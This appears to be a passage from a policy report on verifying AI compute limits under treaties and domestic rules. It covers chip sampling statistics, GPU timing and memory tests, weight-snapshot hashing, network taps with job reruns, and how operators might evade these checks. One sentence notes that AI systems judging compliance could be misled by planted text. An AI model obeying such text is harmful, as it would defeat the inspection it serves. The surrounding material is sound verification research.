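| Random checks | Chance of a find if 1% are bad | Chance of a find if 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, inspectors need about 3/*f* checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting that chips are missing, where *f* is the share missing. This does not depend on the total number of chips, so 300 checks will detect a 1 per cent loss from a million chips as reliably as from 50,000. But the danger depends on how many chips are missing, not on their share. One per cent of 50,000 chips is 500. One per cent of a million is 10,000, and that many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months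 at 40 per cent utilisation. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 500 chips are missing from a million, inspectors need about 6,000 checks.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses what to check at random and the owner can't interfere with the choice. If the owner decides what the inspector sees, 3,000 checks may reveal no more than one. According to KEYT, prosecutors in the server case allege that one compliance auditor received photos and videos of staged servers instead of carrying out the audit, while enjoying entertainment that the company under audit had paid for.

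Advance warning similarly weakens an inspection. Suppose 1 per cent of chips are missing and the owner has time to replace four-fifths of them with borrowed chips. Then *f* falls to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of finding a missing chip in 300 checks falls from 95 per cent to 45 per cent. The 24 hours that the draft treaty gives a country to admit inspectors might be enough to move many servers.

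A sample can also be misleading if inspectors take it all from one hall for convenience. If all the missing chips belong in one of 20 equally large halls, and the inspectors pick one hall at random for all 300 checks, they have only a 5 per cent chance of picking that hall, so they need to sample from the whole list of chips.

Finally, a check may miss a bad chip. If each check recognises a bad chip with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*s*. A check that spots half the bad chips lowers the chance of detection from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. If a replica always passes a visual inspection, *d* is zero and more visual inspections will not find it.

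### Measuring activity from outside and inside the chip

Even a complete inventory of chips doesn't show what they are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools.

Electricity meters are the easiest tool to install. They can reveal a large cluster, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. Adding network and processor data helps. Researchers have built software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, though this was in cooperative settings, where nobody was disguising workloads.

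A high accuracy rate can also be misleading when training is rare. If 200 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of both training and other jobs, it flags 190 training jobs and 490 others. Most of the flags would be wrong, so the software is more useful for choosing jobs to examine than for proving a violation.

Counting operations on the chip itself would replace the guess at utilisation that makes hardware estimates so uncertain. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging software, and whoever controls the machine can reset or falsify them. Ansari describes two designs that are more secure. One spreads thousands of small security circuits over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80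 billion transistors. The other puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that monitors all instructions and data going in and out.

Even with an accurate counter, a regulator would still have to assign the chip's total to particular models and subtract the operations that a rule such as the EU's excludes.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, asked what an outsider can learn when neither the chip nor the computer that controls it is trustworthy. Their idea is to send the chip a puzzle and time the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, it takes longer. They tried three kinds of puzzle:

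- a random search, in which the chip tries inputs until one meets a condition;
- a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before;
- multiplications of very large tables of numbers, which use the same circuits as most AI work.

They ran the puzzles on chips that were idle and on chips that were running language models. The average times were as follows.

| Puzzle | Chip | Idle | TinyLlama (2 GB) | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | Largest model tested |
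|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Nvidia T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s | 51.6 s (Qwen2.5-7B, 9 GB) |
| Chain of calculations | Nvidia T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s | 6.0 s (Llama 2, 12 GB) |
| Large multiplications | Nvidia H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s | 4.7 s (Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB) |

All three puzzles took clearly longer on busy chips, but the length of the delay doesn't reliably indicate what the chip was doing. On the chain of calculations, the 12-gigabyte Llama model caused less delay than the 2-gigabyte TinyLlama, because the models used different circuits. The time taken by the random search also depends heavily on luck. Monfared and colleagues found that these times follow an exponential pattern, which implies that an idle chip would take more than 33 seconds about 17 per cent of the time, so an inspector needs many results before drawing a conclusion. The chain of calculations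 is much steadier, and in one series of 100 runs on an idle chip its time varied by only about 0.02 seconds around an average of 5.2 seconds.

A fourth test fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's fast memory with random data, and the chip must respond to queries about the data at unpredictable times. If the owner moves the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the response arrives at least 0.35 seconds late. On an H100 with 96 gigabytes, the 48-gigabyte model no longer fitted beside the test data, so the test detected it through the delay. A 9-gigabyte model fits in the remaining 36 gigabytes, so this test would probably miss it.

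These experiments are promising, but they are not yet close to an inspection method. Monfared and colleagues set no cut-off between normal and suspicious response times, and report no rates of false alarms or misses. Another chip of the same model can respond in place of the one under test, so inspectors would have to challenge all such chips at once, just as they have to count all halls at once. The tests are also most useful for chips that should be idle or reserved, because a chip that is allowed to serve customers would respond slowly even if its owner were following the rules.

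### Matching weight snapshots to a training record

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to find out which training run a chip had worked on. The chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. It would then compute a hash of the snapshot and store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data.

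The developer keeps a record of each declared training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask the developer to show where in a declared run each snapshot belongs. If a hash matches no declared run, the developer has to explain why. Inspectors can also repeat a short stretch of training to check that one saved version leads to the next. Ansari explains that Shavit suggested doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because cryptographic proof alone would take too much computation.

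The snapshots can be infrequent because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and inspectors need to find only one of those chips. Suppose a secret run used 5,000 of a country's million registered chips, and each saved at least one snapshot during the run. By the sampling formula, inspectors who checked 600 registered chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from the run.

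This design addresses false declarations as well as missing ones. A developer that trained on 16 trillion tokens but wants to report 10 trillion has to produce a shorter record that ends at the same weights. The regulator can also calculate the compute from the record, without estimating utilisation. But a snapshot doesn't show which compute should count, such as whether a student model's total should include its teacher's compute.

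The main uncertainty is whether a developer could fake a convincing record. Ansari reports that Shavit left efficient and provably secure checks to future work, and considers the approach technically plausible but notes that it has no working prototype. The approach also relies on the chip's built-in software. If the owner can alter it, the chip may save snapshots only of permitted models.

### Recording the traffic and running samples again

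Cankaya's draft tries to avoid relying on the AI chips at all. It assumes two rival states, each willing to hack the other's equipment, and watches the cables instead. For a data centre that serves a model to users, the system would work like this:

1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They copy everything that passes, including users' requests and the model's answers.
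2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator receives the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the taps send out nothing else.
3. The operator stores the full records and a list of which hashes belong to which job. It has now committed itself to these records, because an altered one would no longer match its hash.
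4. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching records into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. At least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the inspectors and a third party, run the sampled job again. They check that it produces the recorded output and complies with the agreed rules.
6. If all three agree, a very short result leaves the isolated area. For a compliant job it may consist of nothing more than the hashes that the inspectors asked about.

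The operator fails the check if it can't supply a record that matches its hash. If the repeated job gives a different output, or the three sets of computers produce different results, an investigation follows.

The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose, so it can't prepare a false account of those jobs alone. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to pass future tests too. Cankaya argues that this makes the inspectors' task easier than ordinary computer security. A state cheating secretly has to avoid detection every time, and it should be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

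Cankaya argues for recording individual jobs because the total number of operations reveals too little about compliance with the rules that rival states might agree on, such as using only models that have passed certain tests or banning particular uses. If two data centres each performed 10^25 operations, one serving a tested model and the other an untested one, their totals wouldn't show which was which. Similarly, the share of compute that goes to training doesn't show what the developer trained.

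This argument is convincing for rules about models and their uses. It applies less directly to a cap on training compute, where inspectors want to know the total. But an operator under such a cap has a reason to report training as serving customer requests, so inspectors would need some evidence about individual jobs before they could trust the total. They might be able to get that evidence without recording every request.

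The design is closer to working for serving models to customers than for training them, which is a drawback for compute thresholds. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model mostly on its own, so modest taps at the group's edge are enough. Training sends enormous amounts of data between chips, so inspectors would have to treat the whole training cluster as one group or tap its fastest internal cables. Cankaya lists tapping those cables among the open engineering problems.

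Rerunning a job is also difficult because AI chips round their results at each step, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. To get exactly the same output, the isolated computers must use the same type of chip, weights and software versions as the operator, divide the job among chips in the same way and process the same number of requests together. Cankaya has exactly reproduced a model with 4 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger.

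Some mismatches will have technical causes. If inspectors repeat 3,000 jobs a day and one in 10,000 fails to match for technical reasons, they will see about 110 mismatches a year. An operator that cheats on one job in 1,000 would add about three a day, which would stand out. Cheating on one job in 100,000 would add about 11 a year, which inspectors could easily mistake for technical errors. So the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many unexplained mismatches lead to a closer investigation, and on what the investigators may see.

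An operator might also try to send data past the taps through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks cheap shielding and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take about 25 years, so small leaks from the main servers are probably acceptable. But even a few bits could matter in the isolated area, where the inspectors' own computers handle the operator's weights and customer data.

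Repeating a job shows what the chips computed, but not always whether the rules allow it. Checking against a list of approved models is simple, but deciding whether an experiment counts as capabilities research, or a conversation as a banned use, takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could make the first assessment inside the isolated area, but warns that they would need protection against text written to mislead them.

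### What inspectors could use now

Most methods ready today concern the chips, and most methods that would reveal the computation are not ready. The table draws on Ansari's ratings except for the timing puzzles and the network taps.

| Method | Error or evasion it addresses | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Missing or double-counted chips | Usable now |
| Power meters | Large undeclared clusters | Usable now for rough detection |
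| Factory-to-destruction registry | Chips reinstalled elsewhere | Needs engineering work |
| Location checks | Chips moved to another country | Needs engineering work |
| Timed puzzles and memory tests | Work on chips declared idle | Experiments on single chips |
| Secure counters on chips | Wrong utilisation and false totals | Needs research |
| Weight snapshots | Undeclared or misreported training | Needs research |
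| Network taps and repeated jobs | False or missing job records | Parts exist, but the whole system is a draft design |

Cankaya's system is made of more familiar parts. The Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and telephone companies have long used taps for lawful surveillance. But no exchange has had to protect its taps against a hostile government that owns the building.

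Chips with confidential computing are also on sale. They can prove facts about a job without revealing its contents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them good enough for less sensitive work at a limited scale. Ansari reports that current versions don't cover jobs spread over several AI chips, which include frontier training. Monfared and colleagues cite attacks that broke this protection cheaply.

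Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Experts disagree about whether such hardware can work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A domestic regulator depends less on this hardware because it can question staff and demand documents under threat of a fine. California's audits under SB 27 would be due in October 2028, long before secure counters could be common, so they would have to rely mainly on those powers, inspections and company records.

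Baker and colleagues also emphasise the role of people in verification. Their six layers are built-in chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, though their effectiveness is unclear. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the technical layers until substantial research has been done. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far above the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

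They argue that any one layer could verify compliance if fully developed, and that several would back each other up. If two layers each missed a violation 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But taps, sensors and chip features all have to be in the building where the violation happens, so a secret data centre escapes all three. Adding technical layers therefore helps less with undeclared sites than this arithmetic implies. Whistleblowers and intelligence services don't depend on the list of known sites, so they are more valuable than their low technology might suggest.

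These methods also use some of the operator's computing power. The memory test ties up 60 of an H100's 96 gigabytes for as long as it is in force, but barely slows a model that fits in the rest. Continuous puzzles use more electricity and noticeably slow the chip's normal work. Cankaya wants the tap system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has yet measured the cost of a complete system.

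The loss of secrecy may be the harder drawback to accept. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as where chips are and how much they can compute, can expose other strategic information. An accurate inventory that reassures a treaty partner would also help that partner's military planners. Inspecting code and weights puts a company's most valuable property at risk.

Operators could keep more secrets by using zero-knowledge proofs, which require more computation. These are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the data behind it, so inspectors could verify a job without any of their computers handling the operator's records. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one A100. That is extremely slow, but it is less of an obstacle if inspectors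 check only a random sample of requests. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips working only on proofs could produce about 11,000 a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance, or 0.5 per cent of the fleet. Reproducing the chips' rounding exactly is still difficult with current proofs, and most of them reveal the model's architecture.
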